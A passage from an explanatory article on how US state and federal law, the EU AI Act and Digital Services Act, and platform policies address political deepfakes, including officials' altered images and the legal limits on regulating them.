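By one April 2026 count, 31 states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most either prohibit deceptive media about a candidate or require a disclaimer on it during a set period before a vote. Many exempt satire. These laws apply more clearly to some campaign ads, such as Ken Paxton's ad with a fabricated monologue by James Talarico, than to a sitting president's posts. Levy Armstrong was not a candidate, and neither was Obama when Trump posted the fake arrest. The laws also usually cover only media that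 would fool a reasonable viewer, and the jet video would not.

California's attempt to go further failed in court. One 2024 law banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws, and X and other companies joined the litigation. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law on platforms and that the law on distributors violated the First Amendment.

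The California case shows why satire is hard to regulate. The law on distributors allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but Kohls said the required text was so large that it would fill his screen. A court might uphold a requirement for a smaller disclaimer, but viewers would be more likely to miss it. Elon Musk had also reposted Kohls's video without mentioning that it was a parody, so a video made as a joke could mislead people who saw it on another account.

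Minnesota makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake before an election without the depicted person's consent, intending to harm a candidate or influence the result. A candidate convicted under this law forfeits the nomination or office. This is one of the few penalties that would affect a politician whose supporters tolerate the fake, because it does not depend on how they vote.

In 2025 a federal appeals court denied a request by Kohls and a state legislator to suspend the Minnesota law. It found that Kohls's labelled parodies did not put him at risk of prosecution, and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. X had filed its own challenge that April.

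States have also struggled to make platforms explain how they treat misinformation. TikTok left information about several categories of content out of its filing to California's attorney general because federal courts had found the part of the state's reporting law that covered them unconstitutional. Researchers and voters therefore cannot rely on such a law to learn whether platforms apply their rules to politicians.

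The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban stops a candidate from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent, but it does not clearly cover an openly sponsored attack ad that attributes invented words to the opponent. Federal law also forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's own ads, so they can't block one because it contains a fabrication.

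The First Amendment limits these laws. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The government has a stronger case for punishing a lie that causes a specific harm, such as fraud or defamation. An altered photograph might defame someone, but a misleading picture of a riot with no identifiable people in it would be much harder to prohibit.

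The First Amendment protects private speakers from the government, so a government office has little claim to a constitutional right to publish fakes. But leaders often speak both as officials and as private citizens. To decide whether an official's use of a social media account counts as government action, courts ask whether the official has authority to speak for the government and is using the account for official duties. According to guidance from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the account's appearance and the nature of its posts help answer the second question.

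Courts developed this test largely for disputes over officials who block critics, but a law on fabrications shared by officials would also need to distinguish official posts from private ones. The White House account on X is clearly official. Trump's Truth Social account carries his name and existed before his second term, but he also uses it to announce government decisions. A court might treat some of his posts there as official acts and others as private speech.

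Calling a post official can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Presidents have absolute immunity from damages for official acts, and other federal officials generally have immunity from defamation claims over statements they make as part of their duties. The law that lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of harm excludes libel and slander. A state that tried to punish White House staff for an official post would face the objection that states can't regulate the federal government's operations. Levy Armstrong therefore has a better chance of using the photograph in her criminal case, as her lawyer did, than of winning damages for it.

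### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. The requirement covers public authorities, so an office that used AI to make something like the arrest photograph would have to disclose it. The jet video would probably fall outside the definition. Satire that meets the definition still needs a notice, but it must not spoil the work.

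The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving makers of existing AI tools more time to add machine-readable marks to the tools' output, but it did not propose delaying the duty on people and offices that publish deepfakes.

The disclosure duty applies to the person or body that used the AI, so a leader who reposts a stranger's deepfake does not clearly have to disclose anything. Each member state also decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. Where they cannot, a ministry that broke the rule might face only an order to comply.

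The Digital Services Act partly covers reposts, because it requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate. One measure it lists is marking deepfakes prominently, which platforms can do no matter who shared the file. Like other labels, these marks would address the mistaken belief that a fabrication is real, but probably not people's tolerance of content they know is fake.

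The EU's separate rules on political advertising have applied since October 10, 2025. They require ads to be labeled with who paid for them and which election they concern, but they do not ban fabricated content. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU that month rather than comply. Politicians' unpaid posts may now matter more, since campaigns can no longer buy political ads on those services.

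### Stronger options and their costs

Platforms could end exceptions for officials, like X's, so that a misleading fake gets the same penalty whether a president or a stranger posts it. The main argument against this is that voters can't see how their leader behaves if the post is deleted. People deciding whether to re-elect a president have good reason to see that his office altered a picture of someone it had arrested. A platform could instead keep every such post behind a notice and never recommend it, regardless of who posted it. This would preserve the evidence and reduce mistaken belief, though the notice might have little effect on people who already excuse the fake.

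Platforms could go further by setting stricter rules for official accounts. For example, they could require government accounts to label all altered images of real events, including still photographs, and suspend accounts that repeatedly fail to label them. There is a reasonable case for this, because official accounts reach more people and often publish information the public has to rely on.

The strongest objection is that private companies would be judging elected leaders. Voters can remove a president but not the owner of X, who may also be the president's ally or rival. Leaders also have power over the companies. Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube after they suspended him in 2021. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay $25 million, X about $10 million and YouTube $24.5 million to settle. After these settlements, a company might find it safer to enforce strict rules against a mayor than against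 a president.

If the rule covered only how an image was made, enforcing it would require less political judgment. X's staff would have to decide only whether the White House had changed Levy Armstrong's face, not whether she had led a riot. But the narrower rule would not cover a leader who posted genuine footage with a false caption.

Platforms could also make suspect posts harder to reshare, for example by showing a warning first. TikTok already says it may prompt users to pause before sharing unconfirmed content, and MEXC reported that X's tag came with a warning in the share menu. This could help people who had not realised that an image was fake. But it would not affect the leader's own audience, it would slow down critics who want to expose the fake, and committed supporters could click through the warning.

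A more demanding prompt might reduce tolerance. A platform could ask users for a reason before they reshare a labelled fake, much like the listing exercise in the moral deliberation experiments. But those people were in a study, and many ordinary users would probably type random letters to get past the question.

A narrower law could forbid government staff to publish an altered image of an identifiable person in connection with an arrest, investigation or prosecution. It could still let them crop the image or blur a bystander's face if they kept the original and gave it to the defence. Under professional rules, prosecutors should already avoid public comments that increase hostility towards a defendant, but those rules do not ordinarily bind White House communications staff.

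This duty would cover the arrest photograph but not satire like the jet video. It would also apply whether or not viewers believed the picture, because publishing it would be the violation. The public might support such a duty, since majorities in both parties told YouGov that a president should not post AI-altered content about real events.

Enforcement is the most serious problem, because the executive branch would normally have to act against its own staff. Congress could avoid this by letting the person in the picture sue and waiving the government's immunity in such cases. A president might then argue that Congress was interfering with his power to communicate with the public. The law would also have to cover reposts. Otherwise, an office could evade it by sharing a photograph that a supporter had altered.
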